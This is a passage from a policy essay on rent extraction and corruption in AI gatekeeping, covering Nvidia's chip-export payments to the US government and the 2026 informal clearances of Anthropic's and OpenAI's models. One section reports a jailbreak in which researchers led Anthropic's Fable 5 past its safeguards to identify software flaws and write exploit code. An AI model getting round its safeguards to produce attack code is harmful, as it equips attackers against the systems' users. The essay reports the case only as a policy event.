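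Prosecution may also come too late for AI. Brayton paid in July 2016, and a jury convicted Correia in May 2021, according to the IRS's *Former Fall River mayor sentenced to six years in federal prison* (2021). After nearly five years, an AI model would be long out of date, and if its developer had published the weights, nobody could recall them. The threat of prison might still deter officials, but a conviction would not undo a bad approval.

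The comparison with driving licences is weakest on the standard itself. In Delhi, a driving school's surprise test could show in minutes that a licence holder did not know which pedal was the brake. There is no equally simple test for whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, and experts who examined the same results could honestly disagree about whether to release it. An official could therefore sell a favourable judgement without leaving that kind of proof, and a developer would find it hard to prove that a refusal was corrupt.

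Some parts of an AI review are easier to check, such as whether the developer ran the required tests and kept the results. If Delhi is a guide, a corrupt official would keep these records in order and sell the judgement about whether the results were acceptable, so an auditor who looked only at the file would find nothing wrong.

In Mexico City, an emissions record could be accurate but describe the wrong car, because the machine measured the exhaust of whatever car was on it. A developer could similarly submit a cautious version of its model and release a more capable one, or change the model after approval. Inspectors would have to confirm that customers use the same model they tested. They would also need a rule about retests, because a developer that keeps submitting slightly different versions may eventually pass by luck.

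## What happened when chip makers were asked to pay for export licences?

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use, and it needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell its more powerful ones to China. The licences exist mainly to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military. In 2025 President Trump began asking for a share of the sales.

### From a ban to a price

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, for China so that it would stay within US limits. In April 2025 the administration barred its sale there anyway. Few customers elsewhere wanted a deliberately slowed chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for stock and orders it could no longer use. The company was badly exposed to holdup because it had built the chip for a single market that the government could close.

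By August the administration had changed its mind. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales to China and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down to 15%. Nvidia and its rival AMD both agreed to the 15%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, gave a different account under oath on 2 December 2026. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* quotes him telling congressional investigators that the administration had expressed "an intent or expectation" of payment. Teter said he had replied that Nvidia would not pay, because there was "no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing".

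On 8 December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip that US rules had always kept out of the country, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Huang described the negotiation in a sworn interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026. According to the transcript Cameron quotes, Trump opened at 50%, Huang thought this too high and suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%, which Huang accepted.

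A company might accept any of these rates if it has no other buyer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an H200 sells for $20,000 and costs $6,000 to make. If Nvidia can't sell the chip to anyone else, it gains $4,000 on each sale even when the government takes half the price. At 25% it gains $9,000, and it should agree to any rate below 70%. But if an American customer would pay $20,000 for the same chip, Nvidia has no reason to give the government a share. Nvidia was probably somewhere between these two cases, since it had plenty of other customers but also wanted to keep a foothold in China. Huang told the committees that the market it had left behind there was worth about $100 billion a year.

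The scale of the approvals became public on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, according to Cameron. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

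### How much Nvidia paid

Nvidia paid no share of its H20 revenue. Teter testified that the company had shipped some of the chips, "which wasn't very much", and had not paid the 15% on them. He had an interest in saying so, because he also thought the payment would have been unlawful. But he was under oath, and investigators could check his claim against the company's accounts.

Nvidia owed money on the H200, though much less than the approvals suggest. The licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

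One reason was that Chinese buyers also needed import licences, which their own government granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each buyer's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Shleifer and Vishny's model of two officials who each control a required permit fits this only loosely, because the Chinese government seems to have wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a lower American charge might not have changed that.

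Nvidia's sales figures allow a rough estimate of what it paid. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of the company's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to ifeng's *H200 flows into China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that in the following quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. A 25% share of these combined sales is at most about $820 million. The true figure could differ because the government collected the money as an import duty, and customs officers may not have valued the chips at their final sale price.

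The payments then seem to have stopped. The government issued new export rules on 16 November, and the next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned a week earlier but was back in the post by the time he testified.

| Request | What officials sought | What Nvidia paid | Recipient |
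|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales, from August 2025 | 20% of revenue, then 15% | Nothing, according to Teter | US Treasury |
| White House ballroom, October 2025 | A donation, with a choice of amounts | $25 million | A non-profit trust |
| H200 sales, from December 2025 | 50% of revenue, then 25% | Perhaps up to $820 million in import duty | US Treasury |

### Why the money came in as an import duty

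Teter gave the investigators two legal grounds for refusing to pay on the H20. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department licenses chip exports, bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. An official could argue that a share of later sales is not such a fee, but the Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. Southern states demanded that rule in 1787 because they feared Congress would tax their tobacco and rice.

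The courts allow the government to charge exporters for services they use, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of cargo value for exports, because the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much its owner uses the harbour. A charge of 15% of revenue for reviewing a licence would have had the same flaw, at a rate over a hundred times higher.

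For the H200, the administration taxed imports instead. A Taiwanese manufacturer makes Nvidia's chips, which could otherwise go directly from Taiwan to China. Under the new arrangement they went through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). A 1962 trade law lets the president impose such a tariff if imports threaten national security, and Trump did so in January 2026. The tariff exempted chips bound for American data centres, so it fell mostly on chips that were about to be re-exported.

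Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls this a workaround, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). That seems fair, although the chips also had to enter the United States because the Commerce Department's new licensing rule, also from January 2026, required an independent laboratory there to test them before export. A court might still decide that a duty on goods that enter the country only to leave it is really an export tax.

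Nvidia was the most obvious party to bring that case, but it preferred selling chips with the duty to not selling them. Huang told the committees that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same 25% on its newer Blackwell chips. Sidak expected the prospect of a lawsuit to limit such demands, but it protects the public only when the firm would rather sue than pay, which is not true of a firm buying an exemption it badly wants.

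The law made some difference. Because no rule supported the 15% charge, Nvidia could ship the H20 without paying it. To collect a charge, the administration had to publish one, at a single rate that also applied to AMD's comparable chips. A published duty is easier to criticise than a figure agreed in a meeting, and Congress can repeal it.

### The ballroom donation

Nvidia also gave $25 million towards a ballroom that Trump was building at the White House. The company was asked for the money in October 2025, about two months before he allowed the H200 sales. Huang confirmed the gift under oath (Novaknown, *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom*, 2026).

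Huang testified that the request had come to one of his employees from a White House caller, and not to him from Trump. This caller outlined what other donors had given, and Nvidia's board chose $25 million, the top tier. The company asked for anonymity and paid through the Trust for the National Mall, a non-profit. Huang said it had not occurred to him to call the request inappropriate, and that there was "no relationship" between the gift and the export decision.

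Some accounts go further than this evidence. The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026) reported that, after the interview, Meeks said the administration had sought the donation before it approved the chip sales. That matches the dates, but Novaknown notes that Meeks also said Trump himself had solicited the gift, which the transcript doesn't support. NBC News, relying on one unnamed source, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a Trump fundraiser who works outside government. The White House's pledge form for the ballroom listed O'Rourke as the main contact, so a call from her may differ little from a call from the White House.

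The timing of the gift looks bad for the administration. On 31 October, in the same month as the gift, Huang told reporters that it was up to Trump whether Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips in China. On 13 November, the White House published a list of 37 ballroom donors that did not include Nvidia. Eight days later, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering allowing H200 sales in China.

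But Trump also agreed a trade truce with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, when they met that autumn, which could explain a concession on chips without any donation. Nvidia's gift was not unusual either. A leaked spreadsheet listed 67 donations worth $333 million, and Apple was among the donors. If dozens of companies gave because the president's fundraisers asked, Nvidia might have given whatever it was selling. That would clear Nvidia of buying a particular licence, but the fundraising would still be a concern, since a large company may give to avoid being the one that refused.

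AMD is a possible comparison because it received chip approvals in the same period. If AMD gave nothing to the ballroom, its approvals would suggest that a firm could get a licence without donating. The published donor list can't confirm that AMD gave nothing, because it left out at least one anonymous donor.

To prove bribery, a prosecutor would have to show a corrupt exchange of the gift for an official act, and nothing in Huang's testimony shows that. The 25% duty is even less like bribery, because the money goes to the Treasury and no official can spend it privately. Either payment could still be rent extraction, like the charity donations in McChesney's drag pageant example.

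### What the witnesses had to lose

Much of this account rests on two witnesses whose company still needs licences from the government they described. If Huang had felt threatened in 2025, he would have had good reason not to say so in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The committee's chairmen wanted to embarrass him, and most of the lapses they highlight concern smuggling and espionage, not payments. Still, an interview with so many gaps is weak evidence that nothing else happened.

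The White House also contacted both witnesses' lawyers before the witnesses testified. Cameron reports that the White House counsel's office told Huang's team that Trump did not plan to assert executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications secret, and urged Huang to be thoughtful about what he disclosed. Teter said his lawyers had received an instruction about the privilege, but that he had not read it and it had not limited his answers. Huang's lawyer said nobody had told them to withhold information. During Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December, Trump posted that the federal investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be left to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

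More evidence may come soon. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and Meeks expects further House hearings in January 2027. The senior Democrats on the two congressional tax-writing committees have opened their own investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. They are in the minority, so they can't compel anyone to answer without help from Republicans.

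### Was it a fee, a tax or extraction?

The charge was far above the cost of review. A 25% share of $2.4 billion is $600 million in a single quarter, while the Commerce Department bureau that handles export licences had a budget of about $190 million for the whole of 2024. How Trump looked for a rate is more revealing than the amount. Teter said the president was "casting around", asking what would happen if he added 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, while Huang explained the commercial effect of each. Shleifer and Vishny's corrupt official asks much the same question when setting a bribe, as does any shop when setting a price, whereas a fee meant to recover the cost of a review would depend on how many hours the review took.

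At first, Trump decided both whether Nvidia could sell the H200 and how much it would pay, so the payment was not an ordinary tax. The later import duty was closer to an ordinary tax because it applied to every chip of the same kind, although the president could still change the rate by proclamation.

Outsiders also had little information with which to check the decisions. Nvidia could not have learned from anything published in April 2025 what would make the H20 acceptable again by August. The January 2026 rule was an improvement because it set out conditions for the H200. But licence files are normally confidential. The House committee described its release of some files as the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act, yet even those files leave it unclear why officials approved particular sales. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese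 military companies. The list does not itself ban chip sales to them, and the Commerce Department could argue that conditions on use removed the danger, but nobody outside the government can judge whether they did.

It is harder to tell whether the offer of money changed the decisions. The H20 did not change between April and August 2025, so if it was dangerous in April, the promise of 15% did not make it safer. Rent extraction would produce this pattern, but Nvidia may simply have persuaded the administration. It spent $10 million on lobbying for chip sales to China, and its lawyer, Teter, spoke to officials several times a day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Nvidia also shipped some H20s without paying, so officials did not strictly enforce the 15% as a condition of the licence.

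The two chips also fit different parts of the theory. The H20 was legal to sell until the government banned it and then asked for money to lift the ban, much as Collor did with Brazilian bank accounts. Paying the 15% would have left Nvidia worse off than if nobody had threatened it. The demand was close to pure extraction, although it mostly failed.

Nvidia had never before been allowed to sell the H200 in China, and Huang called the chance to compete there "a big gift for us". Much like the drivers of overweight trucks in Aceh, the company had little to complain about. Any harm would fall on Americans who might one day face a better-equipped Chinese military.

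### Should the public get a share?

The administration argues that a licence to sell in China is extremely valuable and comes from the government, so the public should get some of the proceeds. Huang told the committees that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States". If officials had already decided that the chips were safe to sell, free licences would have left the whole gain with Nvidia's shareholders. Governments routinely charge for access to things they control, such as oil under public land, and economists generally approve if an auction or a published schedule sets the price.

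Critics respond that export controls should not be used to raise money. A $5,000 payment to the US Treasury does not change what an H200 can do in a Chinese military laboratory. After the H20 deal, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, shared the concern at the December 2026 hearing, saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

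A defender could reply that many risks are moderate, and that a charge can make the seller pay for them, as a pollution tax does. Trump did ask for a higher share on the stronger chip. But a charge for risk should depend on the chip and the buyer. The rate for the H200 fell from 50% to 25% because the seller thought 50% was too much, and sales to BYD and Tencent carried the same duty. The administration would have a stronger case if it had published an estimate of the harm and set the rate to match.

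The payments also give the government a reason to approve sales that it might otherwise refuse. It collects $5,000 on every $20,000 chip it lets through and nothing on a chip it blocks. Licensing staff gain nothing personally, which is a safeguard that was missing with the officials in Delhi. But their superiors may want the revenue, and a reviewer who recommends refusal now has to argue for giving it up. This pressure has probably been weak so far, because sales have been small relative to the federal budget. It would be stronger if Blackwell chips went on sale in a market worth $100 billion a year, where a 25% share would bring in $25 billion.

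Trump told the New York Post in the week of Huang's testimony that he had also "thought about" having the government buy or take a stake in Nvidia. Semafor, which Cameron cites, reported that White House officials considered the idea serious but Trump had not yet raised it with the company. This would be an ordinary investment if the government paid the market price and Nvidia was free to refuse. But if Nvidia handed over shares to keep its licences, it would be paying for permission with part of the company, and the payments would continue for as long as the government held the shares.

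A government stake in Nvidia would also affect the company's competitors, because the government would gain from approving Nvidia's exports quickly and AMD's slowly. A duty gives the government no reason to prefer either company, since it brings in the same money whichever one makes the sale.

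## What happened when the US government began clearing models without a licensing law?

Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to require the export licences that Nvidia needs, but no federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model in the United States. Even so, in June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a new model from most of the public until officials dropped their objections.

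### An order that disclaimed any licence

The change began with Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. In April 2026 the company gave a preview version to about 50 organisations so they could fix their own software. The White House objected when Anthropic proposed adding another 70. Officials cited national security, but also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. A government that wants to use a product itself has a reason unrelated to safety to limit other people's access.

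In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. In *Rapid Response* (2026), a Scaling Laws podcast episode from the same week, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball and the hosts discussed why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to vet models before release.

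President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. An earlier outline had allowed the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

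The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This limits what agencies can do under that section but does not affect their powers under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves. A White House official later described the provision as a bar on licensing, which is broader than its wording. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. A president can revise or repeal it at any time, as the law firm Linklaters warned its clients.

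### Anthropic's 18 days under export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

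*Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) identified the directive as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. The Commerce Department can send such a letter without first publishing a rule. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a power over foreign sales could reach a product that Americans were using at home. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, although a company can still challenge them as unconstitutional.

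The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials told the company that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

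Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but the security expert Alex Stamos, interviewed by Tech Policy Press, also disputed that the models were uniquely dangerous. He thought Anthropic was partly to blame for the trouble because it had presented Mythos as far beyond every other model. A cautious official might still have wanted more time, because a model that fails in one minor way three days after release may also fail in ways nobody has found yet.

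On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for what its letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

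Besides promising a repair, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks.

### A request to OpenAI

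Two White House offices asked, but did not direct, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman to make sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

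OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI shared the companies' names with the government. It also says that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the model.

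On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model, which went on general release two days later. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of intervention | Export control directive, legally binding | Request |
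| Timing | Three days after general release | Before release |
| Reason | A reported way past the safeguards | Hacking abilities close to those of Mythos |
| Length of restriction | 18 days | 13 days |
| What the developer did | Trained a new classifier, promised early access, staff and computing power | Limited the launch, sent experts to help with testing |

OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had itself slowed the release to add safety tests. The company then gave the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI may have done this purely for safety, or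 it may have learned in June what officials would ask for, and its behaviour would look the same in either case.

### A framework for invited readers

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. On 4 August officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Officials told the companies that the review would for now exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download.

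Companies without an invitation could not find out what was in the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release it. Five Democratic senators had already written to ask what standards officials used and what had justified the restrictions on Anthropic. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that in September a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. Stan pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

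Open-source developers currently benefit more from being exempt than they would from seeing the rules. But if officials later extended the review to open-weight models, the large companies would already know how to prepare for it.

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a move towards self-regulation that still left other questions open. The accord did not settle what was in the framework. On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had still not published the framework, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered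 or whether developers could share models with foreign governments.

Yicai reported that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the process together. In the GPT-5.6 case, Lutnick wanted approval from every relevant part of the government. That comes close to giving each part a veto, and Shleifer and Vishny expect demands to accumulate under such an arrangement.

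### Voluntary, or a licence in all but name?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the US government now licenses models in effect. His article for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, points out that the government sets the standard, decides who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model. OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's model off the market, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business.

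Conner's main concern is favouritism. Because the rules are secret, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It could clear the model of a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a rival's. It could also demand changes to what a model says about politics. Conner does not claim that any of this has happened.

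The administration's case rests on the danger of advanced hacking abilities, which officials wanted to keep away from criminals and hostile states, Fortune (2026) reported. Few people dispute that these abilities exist, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos before the government asked. The review was also short, and both companies were able to release their models. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

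Some of the disagreement is about what "voluntary" means. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). If so, Anthropic refused a request and received a binding directive, while another developer agreed and did not receive one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies have no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The official who said "no such permission is required" was correct about the law, but a developer deciding how to answer a request would give more weight to what happened to Fable.

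### The three tests applied

None of the company statements or press accounts of the two clearances mentions a fee, donation or other payment. With the chip licences, by contrast, the president named a percentage.

The remaining form of rent to consider is payment in kind. Government testers need computing power to examine a model, so part of what Anthropic offered would support its own review. But the company also promised computing for research and teams to work on "shared government priorities", without specifying the amount of computing or the size of the teams. It described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so an outsider can't tell how much the 18 days of export controls added to them.

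Ordinary discounts make it even harder to compare payments with costs. In September OpenAI agreed to waive a licence fee of $15 per user per month for American governments at every level and to halve their usage charges, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The agreement extended an offer from the year before, and nothing connects it with GPT-5.6. Suppliers often cut prices to win government customers, but a favour in return for clearance could take the same form, and nobody could tell from the contract.

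The process lacks published criteria. Anthropic could not have learned from any public document that a minor jailbreak would lead to a recall. It complained that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and the law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Secrecy may be justified for the hacking tests, which could also help an attacker, but not for the rest of the procedure. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process. Without revealing any tests, officials could publish who decides, how long they may take and how a developer can object.

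The evidence is mixed on whether the government sought concessions unrelated to safety. Anthropic's new classifier addressed the problem that officials had raised, so that part of the bargain was about safety. Officials also restricted a comparable model from OpenAI, a company they were on better terms with, which counts against the theory that they invented a danger to punish Anthropic. But Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could as easily refer to a political favour as to a better safeguard.

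Schneider reported that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently helped to trigger the directive. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little to gain from a recall. A direct competitor would have had a stronger motive to report the same flaw. When nobody outside the government knows how serious a flaw must be to stop a release, a company can profit from reporting a trivial one.

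Anthropic was also in a weak bargaining position. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had filed to go public. Bove observed that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials would switch off the company's models again, could obstruct the share sale. Anthropic therefore had a reason to settle even if officials never mentioned the sale.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

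Anthropic had been in a dispute with the government for months when the export directive arrived. The Defense Department wanted fewer limits on how it could use the company's models, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

In an interview with Mounk, Ball explained why surveillance was a sticking point. The government needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it can often acquire data about people in other ways. AI makes it practical to search far more of that data than human analysts could read.

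The Defense Department could have cancelled its contract over terms it disliked, as any customer may, without extorting anything. The designation went further because it could also make Anthropic lose business with the department's other contractors. Officials were threatening harm to obtain a concession, which fits the definition of rent extraction even though the concession was a change in contract terms and not money. The department argues that a supplier that can forbid some military uses is a real risk to the military. That would be a reason to choose another supplier, but it is less clear why it would make Anthropic's software dangerous when used by a contractor who accepted the limits.

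Other developers could see the government's action against Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems one day after that action, according to the Center for American Progress. The same article, written after the framework was completed in August, said the administration was still in federal court over the designation. A court case that lasts half a year does some of the designation's damage to a company that depends on investors' confidence, even if the company wins.

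### When a request becomes a threat

American courts have dealt with informal pressure before. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but its letters mentioned prosecution, and police officers visited a distributor to ask what it had done in response. The distributor pulled the books from the shelves. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, although distributors had technically been free to ignore the letters.

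The court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurance companies. The NRA alleged that, after a school shooting in 2018, she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that the agency would be less interested in pursuing their violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to stop dealing with it, but they may not threaten enforcement to suppress its views.

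Courts look at the official's power over the listener, the wording and tone of the message, any mention of consequences, and whether the listener understood it as a threat. A threat can therefore count even if the official never states it openly. Some of the insurance was illegal, but that did not help Vullo. By the same reasoning, a genuine safety problem with a model would not excuse an official who used the problem to extract something else.

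*Vullo* would apply most directly to Conner's fear that officials might demand political changes to a model's answers. It would help less against a demand for money, a new factory or free computing power, because the First Amendment protects speech. Against those demands, companies would have to rely on criminal bribery and extortion law, or argue that the agency had exceeded its powers. Courts have also not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech. Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called the First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and expected national security to make such cases hard to win.

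A legal challenge also needs someone willing to sue. The insurers in *Vullo* settled with the regulator, and the case reached court only because the NRA, the target of the pressure, brought it. Anthropic and OpenAI both cooperated. Customers who lost access to Fable might try to sue, but in *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court turned away social media users who could not show that government pressure had caused the platforms to remove their posts. Even after the NRA's victory, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

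### Would a statute raise or lower the risk?

The events of 2026 suggest that officials can sell permission even when the law doesn't require any, contrary to what opponents of AI licences often assume. The government used an export law to take Fable off the market, and it pressured Anthropic with a power meant to keep unreliable suppliers out of military systems. Neither power came with a deadline or a published standard for AI models.

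Anthropic concluded that Congress should act. Even on the day it lost its two models, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Conner, who trusts this administration far less, also wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes no side, but suggests that Congress may want to consider how the Anthropic episode affects companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary process.

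A serious counterargument is that an informal power has weaknesses that protect developers. Its legal basis is doubtful, each use attracts attention, and the officials who exercise it have to deny that it exists. A new president could drop the process in a day. A licensing statute would remove the legal doubt and make every covered model wait for a decision. Officials could then stop a release by not acting on an application, instead of having to take an unusual step. The next administration would inherit the power, along with an agency whose staff and budget depended on keeping it.

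This reply is right about what a new licence would add, but the power officials used in June is already permanent. The Export Control Reform Act and the Defense Department's power to exclude suppliers will both remain in force even if a future president revokes Executive Order 14409.

The size of the threat depends on the details of the law. Take the company that would lose $200 million from a four-week delay. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that officials will carry out a threat under the informal system, it should pay no more than $60 million to avoid it. A licensing law with no deadline would be worse, because an official could impose the delay simply by not answering, and the company might pay up to $200 million. A law that let the company release its model once the official was a week late would be slightly better than the informal system, because the most the company could lose would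 be $50 million.

That calculation assumes the new law replaces the old powers. If Congress created a licence and left the export rules unchanged, a developer could pass the new review and still receive a directive three days after releasing its model.

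## Can private verifiers replace a government gatekeeper?

A government could also let private companies, rather than its officials, review AI models. Many American states already do this with cars. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that left vehicle inspections to competing private firms and 11 that ran their own test centres. Proposals for AI would let each developer choose among several independent private verifiers, which the government has authorised to check whether developers meet a safety standard.

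### How a market in verifiers would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments are too slow to write technical rules for AI and that industry bodies have no democratic mandate to write them. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would need a verifier under their plan.

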